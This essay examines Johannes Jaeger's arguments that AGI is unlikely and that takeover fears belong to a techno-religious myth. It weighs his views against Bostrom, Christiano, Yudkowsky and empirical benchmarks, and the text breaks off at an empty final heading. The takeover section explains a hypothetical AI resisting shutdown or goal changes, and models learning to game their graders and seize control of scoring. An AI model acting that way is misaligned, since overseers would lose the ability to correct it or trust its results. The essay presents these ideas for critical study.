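# Johannes Jaeger's case against AGI hype and fears of AI takeover

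## Jaeger's position and the views it rejects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work a human can. Leading AI laboratories are trying to build one, and some of their founders expect it within a few years. Other researchers fear that such a system, or a more powerful successor, will take control away from people. Johannes "Yogi" Jaeger, a developmental biologist turned philosopher in Vienna, thinks both groups are wrong because both, in his view, take minds and organisms to be computations. He thinks the danger of AI lies in how people build it, deploy it, profit from it and hand their judgment over to it.

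### From fly genetics to philosophy

Jaeger began his career in the laboratory, studying the fruit fly *Drosophila* and other flies. He then modeled gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off as an embryo develops, and studied how those networks evolve. He later ran a research group and then an institute for the philosophy of biology, according to the speaker's biography for *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (2025), a session at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a large hacker convention in Germany. He told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, that he had "probably always been more of a philosopher" and now does biology with philosophical methods.

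In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that he had last held an academic position ten years earlier and had struggled to make ends meet since. He works mostly outside universities, as a freelancer and as associate faculty at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, and holds a high-school teaching diploma as insurance. He said that frustration with his tools had driven him throughout. Modellers in biology still rely on mathematics that physicists devised for planets and springs, and he kept running into its limits when he applied it to living things. He spent years building computational models and still calls them good tools, but he objects to them as a worldview.

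His book in progress, "Beyond the Age of Machines", which he is publishing online as he writes it, asks what a science would look like that did not treat the world as a machine. His view of AI is spread over shorter texts and recordings:

- **2023:** "Machine Metaphysics and the Cult of Techno-Transcendentalism", an essay on his website. Jäger's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, on the wiki of the P2P Foundation, consists of two long extracts from it.
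- **2023, with a journal version in 2024:** the academic statement of the case, by Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*.
- **28 December 2025:** the 39C3 workshop, an hour-long discussion that he led with a co-host and opened with a short summary of the 2023 essay.
- **26 February 2026:** a talk at the Medical University of Vienna, to a symposium on "hybrid minds". The text is Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*.
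- **2026:** the conversation with Sheffield. The episode is undated, but the two discuss Moltbook, a network for AI agents that opened in January of that year.
- **1 July 2026:** the Brain Inspired interview.

Jaeger's tone varies a good deal with his audience. The paper is the most careful of these texts and the best guide to how strong a claim he wants to defend. In the talks and interviews, he calls the people he disagrees with a cult, and some of them grifters.

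### What Jaeger claims

Jaeger begins by rejecting computationalism, also called computational functionalism, which he defines as the view that the mind consists of rule-based patterns that can be separated from the cells and chemistry underneath. If this view is right, the same patterns could run on any suitable hardware, and a mind could in principle move from a brain to a machine. Jaeger objects that living things, unlike computers, continuously build themselves. He told Brain Inspired that computation is one of the things a brain does, but that brains did not evolve for it.

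In the 2023 essay, Jaeger argues against a much broader claim, that a digital computer could exactly reproduce every physical process in the universe. He calls this the fundamental assumption of "techno-transcendentalism", his name for the belief system that joins computationalism to hopes of salvation through technology. Someone can think that minds are computations without having an opinion about whether rocks and galaxies are, so an argument against the universal claim does not refute the claim about minds.

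From the nature of minds Jaeger moves to the prospects of AGI, and here a good deal depends on his definition. Following the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat, Jaeger counts seven abilities as the minimum for general intelligence:

- reasoning;
- problem solving;
- learning;
- using common sense;
- defining and adjusting one's own goals;
- dealing with ambiguous, ill-defined situations;
- creating new representations of what one knows.

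Jaeger argues that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be properly formalized, and that current AI deals only with these. The ability most important to his argument is setting goals. An organism's goals come from its own need to stay alive, while an algorithm's goals always come, however indirectly, from a person who wrote the instructions, chose the data or set the target.

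This is why he wants to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", meaning algorithms that imitate what humans do, though he admitted to Sheffield that the term would not catch on. Where the imitation is useful, he prefers "intelligence augmentation". Jaeger grants that algorithms beat people at chess, go, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs, and he expects them to keep surprising us. A machine's success at a well-defined task is therefore no evidence against his theory, but we can also infer fairly little from the theory about how much such a machine could do.

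In the paper, Jaeger calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework, and he uses the same words for an AGI running free of its human-made environment. He puts the chance of a language model ever acquiring the agency of an organism at almost infinitesimally small. He calls superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, an unrealistic myth. By 2026 he had mostly stopped speaking in probabilities. He told the Vienna symposium that present architectures "cannot, by design" support selfhood or sentience, and that this is not an open empirical question. He therefore called talk of AGI and superintelligence "moot speculation".

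That last inference is hasty, because sentience and general capability are different properties. A proof that a machine cannot feel would not settle what it can do. The two versions of the claim also differ in kind. New evidence can change an estimate of probability, whereas a claim about what a design rules out depends on the reasoning behind it.

Both versions apply only to computers as people now build them. Jaeger allows for a radically different kind of machine that maintains and manufactures its own hardware, and he predicts that if AGI ever arrives, it will come out of a biology laboratory. "It's going to be a disaster", he told Sheffield, and he asked why anyone would want to create an agent smarter than its makers. He is closer to the people who warn of takeover than his rhetoric suggests, because he agrees that a real artificial agent would be a menace, though he disputes that anyone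 is close to building one.

Jaeger's practical conclusion is that attention should go to existing AI and what people do with it. He treats "alignment", the field's word for getting AI systems to do what people want, as a matter of adjusting powerful tools to human needs through social and political means as well as better design. He calls regulation "urgent and indispensable". In moving from his second claim to this third one, Jaeger assumes that only a system with goals of its own, in his biological sense, could take power from people.

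### The promise of AGI

People who expect AGI soon usually describe it in different terms from Jaeger's. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and thinks one may be only years away. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a lower bar he calls "minimal AGI", roughly an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Legg has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%.

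These performance-based definitions specify what a system must be able to do, but not how it does it, whether it is alive, or where its goals come from. A machine could meet Legg's definition and still fail Jaeger's test because a human had set its task. In that case, the two sides would disagree only about what to call the machine.

Hassabis's test is more awkward for Jaeger because it targets something he says algorithms cannot do. Einstein arrived at general relativity by replacing the force of gravity with curved space and time, rather than by calculating further within Newton's physics. This looks very much like creating a new representation of existing knowledge. Jaeger could reply with his view that any correlations an algorithm finds were already in its data, hidden from human observers. But if that reply covers even the discovery of general relativity, it is unclear what an algorithm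 could ever do that would count as evidence against him.

Transhumanism goes well beyond hopes for AGI. It is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including death. Its boldest proposal is mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Uploading depends on computationalism, because a mind can be transferred only if it is a pattern that can exist outside the brain. Jaeger puts the probability of achieving immortality this way at "basically zero". The forecasts of Hassabis and Legg don't depend on computationalism, since one can predict that a machine will do a physicist's work without assuming that the physicist's mind could be uploaded.

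### The fear of takeover

In this debate, a takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humans against human wishes. People who fear a takeover usually class it as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for this fear in the paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument rests on two theses.

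Bostrom calls the first the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends. That skill doesn't guarantee wise or kind ends, so one cannot count on a very capable system to work out for itself that it ought to treat people well. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely a system with bad goals is to appear.

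The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, that certain intermediate steps will help an agent in a wide range of circumstances, whatever its final goal. Bostrom expects sufficiently intelligent agents to recognize this. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to acquire metal and energy because it can use them to make more paperclips. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because either would stop it from making paperclips. These reasons all come from its goal, not from a survival instinct or a dislike of people.

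On Brain Inspired, Jaeger called the paperclip maximizer a "stupid idea". He argued that such a machine would soon run out of materials, as any runaway organism does in an ecosystem, and that "we can pull the plug of that at any time". The first reply is reasonable as ecology, but it doesn't rule out harm from what the machine uses up before it stops. In the second, he assumes the point in dispute, because according to the instrumental convergence thesis a capable system would try to prevent people from unplugging it. Jaeger would need to show that no algorithm could act that way, or that none could succeed.

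Bostrom does not explain where a dangerous goal would come from. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, offers a more concrete worry. He has warned for years that AI systems could take over, and in the essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) he traced part of the danger to training that rewards what people can measure. In training, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If an unhelpful answer scores well, for instance because it looks right to the grader, training reinforces it, and the model can learn to game the grading. If Bostrom's second thesis is also right, a sufficiently capable system bent on high scores would have a reason to gain control over whoever, or whatever, does the scoring.

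This account does not require the model to be alive or to have chosen its goal. Christiano and Jaeger agree that an AI system's goals come from the people who train it. Jaeger concludes that the system is a tool, while Christiano thinks the trouble arises because people supply the goals and are not good at specifying what they want.

### Opposed camps under one heading

Jaeger treats enthusiasts and alarmists as parts of a single movement. The 39C3 announcement says that both "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, and "doomers" see the coming of superintelligent machines as a good thing. Accelerationists hope to live forever in the cloud, while doomers, as the announcement describes them, welcome human extinction because they regard humanity as a stage on the way to something better.

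A few people hold that last view, but it is not what "doomer" ordinarily means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably the best-known people called doomers, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to the development of superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone and want to prevent that. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), a central accelerationist text, Marc Andreessen opposes slowing AI down because he thinks delay would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

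Jaeger has reason to group the two camps together. Both hold the belief he mainly attacks, that machines far more capable than humans are possible and may come soon. Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of takeover, also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But the camps disagree about policy. Andreessen would have governments clear the way for the next generation of models, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have them forbid it. On this question Jaeger is nearer to the people he calls doomers, since he told Sheffield that accelerationism is out of control and that "we need to slow down".

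## Why Jaeger thinks computers cannot become agents

### What a computer can calculate

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. The table can itself be written on the tape, so a single machine, called a universal Turing machine, can run any algorithm. Today's computers are finite approximations of it. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a universal Turing machine can carry out every effective calculation, roughly anything a person could work out by following rules by rote. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective calculation" has no exact definition, but hardly anyone disputes it.

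Jaeger accepts the Church-Turing thesis. In the 2023 essay, he attacks a much stronger claim, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a computer could exactly reproduce every physical process. In his view, Deutsch's conjecture does not follow from the thesis, since Turing was describing people who calculate and Deutsch was describing nature. He also sees no evidence for the conjecture. Classical physics and general relativity contain real numbers that no algorithm can compute, and quantum mechanics adds indeterminacy.

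These objections concern exact computation. Jaeger accepts approximation, which is good enough to steer a spacecraft past Jupiter even though the equations for the spacecraft's motion contain the same real numbers. The objections also apply to every physical process. The transistors in a laptop obey the same physics as the cells in a brain, so if no physical process is exactly computable, that doesn't distinguish the brain from the laptop.

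Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers a similar argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport replies that they have shown only that such modeling is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Jaeger needs an argument specifically about organisms, and he bases it on the cell.

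### How a cell makes itself

Jaeger takes his diagram of the cell from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who built on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. It links three processes:

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into amino acids and joins these into chains. Enzymes, which are folded proteins, make the reactions possible.
2. The chains fold into working proteins. Most fold by themselves, but only if the cell's interior, its milieu, has the right acidity and the right concentrations of salts and other molecules.
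3. Transporters in the cell's membrane maintain the milieu by letting substances through or pumping them in and out. The transporters are folded proteins too, and metabolism supplies the fats that make up the membrane.

The dependencies are circular, because metabolism and the milieu require folded proteins, and proteins need the milieu to fold. The cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it continuously produces and assembles all its own working parts. Jaeger calls this organizational closure, and it is what he means by self-manufacture, or autopoiesis. It differs from ordinary feedback, in which a thermostat, for example, adjusts an existing heater but does not make it.

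Engineers keep a computer's software and hardware strictly apart so that one machine can run any program. As a result, a program cannot build the machine it runs on. Even if the program controlled a chip factory, something would have to make the factory's machines, and something else would have to make the machines that make those. Jaeger thinks this regress stops only where people supply the parts. He thinks connecting computers in networks, adding randomness or putting the program into a robot makes no difference, because people still provide the hardware and the rules for communication.

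The regress proves less than Jaeger wants. No cell builds itself from nothing either, since each inherits a full set of working parts from a parent cell, and Jaeger admits that how the first cell got going is a serious puzzle. If people built a group of factories that could then repair and replace all their own machines, the regress would end in the same way. Nobody has built anything like that. In the 2023 paper, Jaeger lists what it would take, including materials much easier to reconfigure than today's, and doubts that anyone will manage it soon. That is probably a sound judgment about engineering, but it doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

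In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), Joshua Bongard, a computer scientist who works on robots, and Michael Levin, a biologist, reject a sharp line between organisms and machines. Like Jaeger, they dislike treating life as clockwork, but they think that people who draw this line have an outdated idea of machines. Some printing machines already make and assemble almost all of their own parts. Organisms sometimes do keep data apart from hardware. In flatworms, a pattern of voltages across the cells stores the shape that the animal will regrow after an injury. Experimenters who rewrote this pattern, without changing any genes, produced worms that permanently grew two heads. Bongard and Levin also used an algorithm to design small moving bodies, which their team built from frog skin and heart cells.

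The flatworms count against Jaeger's claim that organisms have no separation of hardware and software. The frog-cell bodies weaken his argument less, because they are made of living cells and he already expects any AGI to come from a biology laboratory. Bongard and Levin make it hard to believe in a permanent gulf between organisms and machines, but a language model in a data center is still far from the living end of their continuum.

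### Rosen's disputed proof

Rosen went further and argued, most fully in *Life Itself* (1991), that no computer can completely simulate a system with the circular organization of a cell. Jaeger explains the difficulty with the phrase "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by referring to a group that includes it. Mathematicians call such definitions impredicative. This one is harmless, but in the cell one has to define protein folding and the upkeep of the milieu in terms of each other. Jaeger concludes that nobody can list in advance all the states the cell might get into, so any simulation will miss some of them.

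Rosen's proof uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. It depends on a contrast between two kinds of model. An analytic model describes a whole system by its measurable properties, such as a car's speed and number of passengers. A synthetic model builds a system from separate parts. Rosen assumed that for "mechanisms", the systems a computer can simulate, one kind of modelling reverses the other, and concluded that organisms are not mechanisms.

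Jaeger presents this as settled. In the 2023 essay, he says that Rosen's student Aloysius Louie later derived the result in an airtight way and that it has survived every attempt to refute it. But in 2006, the computer scientists Chu and Ho argued in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* that some of Rosen's central notions were ill defined, and concluded that the proof was wrong. Louie answered in 2007 that Rosen had called life noncomputable but had never called artificial life impossible. Chu and Ho replied that they had meant artificial life in software. They and Louie did not resolve their disagreement about the proof itself. Louie's correction means that even a sound version of the theorem would leave room for artificial organisms made of chemicals.

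In a second article, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) traced the theorem to two crucial assumptions, one of them the assumption about mechanisms. They also wrote that nobody had produced a convincing living system in software or given a firm argument that life cannot be modelled as computation.

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's circular diagram in a computable form. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman accept that result and draw a more modest conclusion from Rosen's work. They say that computers may be able to simulate most of what an organism does, but that no model fixed in advance will capture all of it. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic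 leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians rarely run into such statements in practice, and they can always extend the theory to include a new one.

On this reading, Rosen's theorem gives little support to the case against AGI. A machine that does a person's work does not have to simulate that person completely, and if the gaps in the simulation are as rare as those Gödel found in formal systems, hardly anyone would notice them.

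### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Jaeger also uses the cell against a thought experiment meant to show that minds could run on computers. The computer scientist Hans Moravec proposed it in *Mind Children* (1988), and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of it in 1995. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with an electronic device that does exactly what the neuron did. You notice nothing, and the surgeon carries on until no neurons are left. No single swap seems to have ended your mind, so your mind must still be there, and it must depend on what the parts do, not on their material. Chalmers, who was concerned with consciousness, found it hard to believe that your experience could fade along the way while your behaviour stayed the same, because you would go on sincerely describing vivid colours that you no longer saw.

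Jaeger compares the gradual replacement of neurons with artificial parts to the ship of Theseus, whose rotting planks were replaced one by one. He says this works for a ship because a plank has a fixed job. But a neuron responds to hormones and to neighbouring cells of other kinds, and its behaviour depends on its history. As he reads them, Moravec and Chalmers assume that only a neuron's electrical pulses matter, which is what they need to show. He also points out that a brain, unlike a ship, can't go into dry dock. Each replacement takes time, and he says that for all anyone knows the mind disappears at a particular one, and that anyone who disagrees should do the experiment.

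Jaeger's point about neurons is a good objection to the claim that anybody could build the device. But Moravec and Chalmers suppose that the device does everything relevant that the neuron did. To answer them, Jaeger would have to show that no device could do this, and for that he would have to rely on Rosen again. His point about dry dock is weaker, because a person can lose a single neuron without ill effect.

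The thought experiment is about consciousness and personal identity. If it fails, computationalism loses one of its supporting arguments, and people who hope to upload themselves have reason to worry. But we can't conclude anything from that about how well a machine could design a bridge or run a company.

### Goals, relevance and coconuts

Jaeger bases his claims about what machines can do on another consequence of self-manufacture. A cell dies if it stops manufacturing itself, so staying alive is a goal that nobody had to give it. This goal is the basis of organismic agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals, and it makes some things good for the cell and others bad. A program needs no effort to go on existing. Jaeger observes that it can be stored, erased and reloaded without affecting its performance.

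This leads Jaeger to relevance realization, which means picking out what matters in a situation before there is a defined problem to solve. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world every problem is already well defined, as in chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning. In a large world information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and one first has to work out what the problem is. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it needs a limited set of possibilities to search. Limiting the set requires knowing what is relevant, but finding that out is another search, which needs a limited set of its own. He thinks organisms escape this regress because their needs give them somewhere to start.

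Jaeger's own example of a bacterium that can tell food from poison raises a problem for his argument. The bacterium never had to work out the difference, because evolution equipped it to tell them apart. If natural selection can build in a sense of what is relevant, it is not obvious why training couldn't do the same for a program. Jaeger would answer that food matters to the bacterium and nothing matters to the program. He may well be right, but a system's abilities depend on picking out what is relevant to a task, which it can do without caring how the task turns out.

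In their 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues argue for the same claim using everyday objects. Their central term is "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's word for the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer it. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a tractor chassis or a wine rack, with bottles in the cylinders, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce one from another. Knowing that the block can hold down paper, for example, does not tell you that it can crack coconuts. They say an algorithm can only draw inferences from categories that its designers supplied, explicitly or not, so it will never find a truly new use.

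Jaeger and his co-authors imagine a robot whose task is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way of knowing that this discovery brings it closer to its goal and that pushing the block to the left does not. Since it would have to combine several such steps, it could succeed only by luck.

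Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. For the planning programs they discuss, a programmer would have to write all this in, but a language model learns it from its training text. They anticipate this point and answer that people still choose the data and the training goal. That is true, but a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on things learned earlier about edges and shells. The lack of a complete list of uses is not an obstacle either, because people manage without one. They think of a use when they need it, and the argument does not show that an algorithm can't.

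*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats affordances in a way that looks easier to engineer, as elements of a predictive model. In this account, the brain forecasts the results of the actions open to it, including some that will become possible only later, and selects among them. Programs can forecast and select too. But the account describes how animals choose, and it leaves open whether a robot could come up with the coconut trick.

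Another premise of Roli and colleagues is that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organization. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objects that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The commenter is right about memory, but no amount of memory would meet the demand that a system build and maintain itself.

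### Proofs, unfamiliar games and paid work

Mathematics is a good place to start testing these claims against what machines do. Proving a stated theorem is a small-world task because the statement is fixed and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

Jaeger already accepts that algorithms can produce long proofs, so a machine's solution to even a famous problem doesn't undermine his 2023 paper. The 2022 paper is more vulnerable because Roli and colleagues say in it that mathematical insight "is not algorithmic". They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and described the work as stumbling through dark rooms in search of the light switch.

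Jaeger could say that whatever a machine proves was implicit in the axioms all along. So was Wiles's proof.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a more awkward case. Its game-like environments come without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and what counts as success.

In the 2023 essay, Jaeger says that algorithms will never turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones in new situations. A model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 is doing something close to that. He can fairly answer that each environment in the test is a finite digital world with a win condition set by a designer, so the model finds its goal rather than choosing it. This answer defends his claim about goals better than his claim about relevance, because finding out what counts as success in an unfamiliar setting is a good part of what he means by relevance realization.

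The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closest to a large world. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Clients frame part of the problem in their briefs, so a good result does not show that a machine can frame a problem from nothing. But if computers cannot do loosely defined work because of how they are designed, scores should stay near the bottom however much the models improve in other ways.

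If AI does better on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on open-ended ones, the pattern resembles Jaeger's division between small and large worlds. A more mundane explanation may be that developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems when a computer can mark the answers, which it cannot do for something like a marketing plan. In that case, AI should improve more slowly at open-ended work than at mathematics, whereas if Jaeger is right, it should hardly improve at all on some open-ended tasks.

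None of these tests provides evidence about whether a machine could have goals of its own, because people set the task in each. It is doubtful that any test could. Roli and colleagues raise the possibility that a sophisticated imitation of an agent can't be told from a real one, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms than its rivals do, including how living things maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to accept the theory as biology, but it does not identify anything that a good enough imitation would fail to do.

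## The claim that AGI hopes and fears form a salvation myth

Many people talk about superintelligence as though it were certain to arrive, even though the arguments about machine minds are unsettled. Jaeger thinks their confidence comes from a religious belief that they mistake for science, rather than from the evidence.

### A creed about computation

In the 2023 essay, Jaeger calls techno-transcendentalism a creed built on universal computability. He considers the movement cultish because, he says, nobody may openly question its basic assumptions. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that no science is free of philosophy and that some scientists fail to examine theirs. Dennett was himself a leading defender of the idea that the mind works like software.

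The charge that nobody may ask questions is wrong. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer following rules for handling symbols does not understand them, and philosophers have debated his paper ever since. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes computationalism as popular among AI scientists but strongly opposed by people who see intelligence and consciousness as products of biological evolution. Jaeger has a stronger case when he says that recent discussions of AGI seldom mention metaphysics.

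### The parts of the myth

Jaeger also compares techno-transcendentalism to the salvation story of medieval Catholicism. He and his co-host, an IT security specialist who goes by LJ, developed the comparison in the abstract for their 39C3 workshop. They wrote the abstract during a debate over the congress's decision to cancel a talk by the AI researcher Joscha Bach, whose emails with the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had become public.

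The story Jaeger and LJ describe starts with an approaching end, in which the world falls apart and machines surpass human abilities. The machines take the place of God, and mind uploading provides eternal life. For the devil, Jaeger and LJ point to the investor Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, whom they describe as a sinister force that keeps technology from saving humanity. The chosen few are a small group of billionaires who expect to survive the coming crisis without having to worry about the other 98 percent.

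The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, whose book they cite, had noticed the resemblance herself. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, she recalls reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil after attending a Bible school. Kurzweil, like the theologians there, divided history into epochs. In his scheme, human intelligence begins to merge with technology in the present epoch, the fifth, and people will later "resurrect" their minds on supercomputers.

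In *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, Latzer lists four attributes of God that transhumanists hope to acquire: omniscience from generative AI, omnipresence from settling space, omnipotence from creating virtual life, and eternal life from mind uploading. Latzer, a media researcher at the University of Zurich, admits that this religion has no church, clergy or gods to worship, but he calls it a religion because digital technology gives people meaning, orientation and a sense of belonging. That definition is so broad that it would also cover much of politics and sport. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger rejects the label in the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), mainly because AI offers no personal relationship with the divine.

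People often use the comparison to religion as an insult. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* says that opponents of climate scientists call them fanatics too, though it does find striking echoes of old Christian debates in talk about AGI. But an idea can sound religious and still be right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought the theory owed too much to Genesis, but later observations supported it. A resemblance to religion may help explain why AGI attracts or frightens people, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build it.

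### Seven movements in one acronym

Jaeger and LJ use the acronym TESCREAL for the family of ideas they oppose. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it for seven overlapping movements, the first of which is transhumanism. Short definitions of the other six come from Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay critical of the grouping:

- extropianism: people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman minds;
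- singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term;
- cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to help people make good decisions and form true beliefs;
- effective altruism: a community that uses reason and evidence to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism: effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

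In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls these ideologies a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI, and also links them to the warnings of extinction.

The movements do share people and a history. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of superhuman AI, decided within a few years that it would be dangerous, and has warned about it ever since. His career fits Jaeger's view that the hope and the fear grow out of the same belief in powerful machines. But the acronym would have covered Yudkowsky both before and after he changed his mind, so it is a poor guide to what somebody wants done. It also covers people with no particular interest in AI. Grba, a critic of effective altruism, acknowledges that the movement began with current problems such as health and poverty, and that many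 members turned to the distant future only later.

### Fear without salvation

The fear of takeover fits the myth badly. It includes an approaching end and something like a devil, but no eternal life and no chosen few who are spared. It would fit better if doomers welcomed extinction, as the workshop claimed, but Yudkowsky does not. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as saying that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

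On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for strict monitoring and enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Thiel regards this sort of campaign as the enemy. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained recordings of his Antichrist lectures in 2025, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant by the Antichrist.

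People can also worry about AI without wanting to live forever. Another page on the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, has endorsements from two people who came to the subject through national security. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the White House National Security Council, calls the book an urgent plea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. Authors choose endorsements to promote a book, so these two endorsements don't show how common such views are among officials.

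A survey from Switzerland gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of a representative sample of 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over, questioned online for the University of Zurich's *World Internet Project* (2025). The researchers asked whether there would one day be general-purpose AI superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life, which they call AGI, though it is close to what others call superintelligence. Of the respondents, 45% expected it, 28% did not and 27% were unsure. Among those who expected it, 59% thought it would arrive within five years. Asked how such AI would affect humanity, 60% of respondents said negatively, 24% neutrally and 17% positively.

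Latzer and colleagues count the expectation of AGI as a transhumanist belief, but their other results make that doubtful. They also asked about "convergent technologies", which combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Only 21% agreed that these could be used to develop people's physical and mental abilities, 19% that they could outdo biological evolution, 14% that there is a moral duty to use them, and 8% that they could solve almost all of society's problems.

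Since 45% of the survey's respondents expected AGI and only 17% thought it would be good for humanity, at least 28% expected it without thinking it would do good. That group is more than half of those who expected AGI, and its members can hardly be looking to AGI for salvation. However, the survey covers only one country and does not show what people feared, which may have been unemployment.

The questions about religious experience provide less convincing evidence. In the survey, 23% agreed that the suggestions they get from their favourite digital services sometimes seem to come from a "higher, inexplicable instance". Latzer reports this as a belief in a higher power, but a respondent could have been thinking of the company's software. He also counts it as ritual that 28% call these services an integral part of their daily routine, but so are ordinary habits with no religious meaning, such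 as brushing one's teeth.

### Metaphysics and inevitability

Jaeger also has complaints about how the industry and its supporters present AI that don't depend on the comparison with religion. He told Sheffield that people who ask what lies behind a machine's behaviour are accused of doing metaphysics, while the equally metaphysical assumption that the mind is a machine is treated as science. He traces this assumption to Descartes, who lived when clocks were the most advanced machines, and thinks people are now making the same mistake with computers.

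Jaeger is right that nobody has established computationalism by experiment. But he contradicts himself in *The Cyborg Myth* when he says that no experiment could test it, even in principle, and then challenges its defenders to prove him wrong by replacing a brain's neurons one by one. If no experiment could support computationalism, it is hard to see how one could support his own view that a mind needs material able to build itself. Yet he calls that view scientific and says it needs more empirical support.

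Jaeger was more careful with Sheffield, saying that all science rests on some assumptions and that we should call them trustworthy, not certain. By that standard, executives who announce the arrival of AGI as a fact deserve his criticism, and so does Jaeger himself when he denies that machine sentience is an open question.

Jaeger also objects to predictions that superintelligence is inevitable, because he hears them as telling people that resistance is futile. He defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as a social movement with its own ideas about who should own the means of production. But he has no real plan for slowing AI down, and expects it will take a major breakdown to persuade enough people. When Sheffield said that nobody would ever get a global treaty banning AI, Jaeger did not object. Yudkowsky and Soares reject inevitability more firmly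 than he does, writing that stopping the race is realistic if world leaders come to understand the danger.

### Who pays for the story

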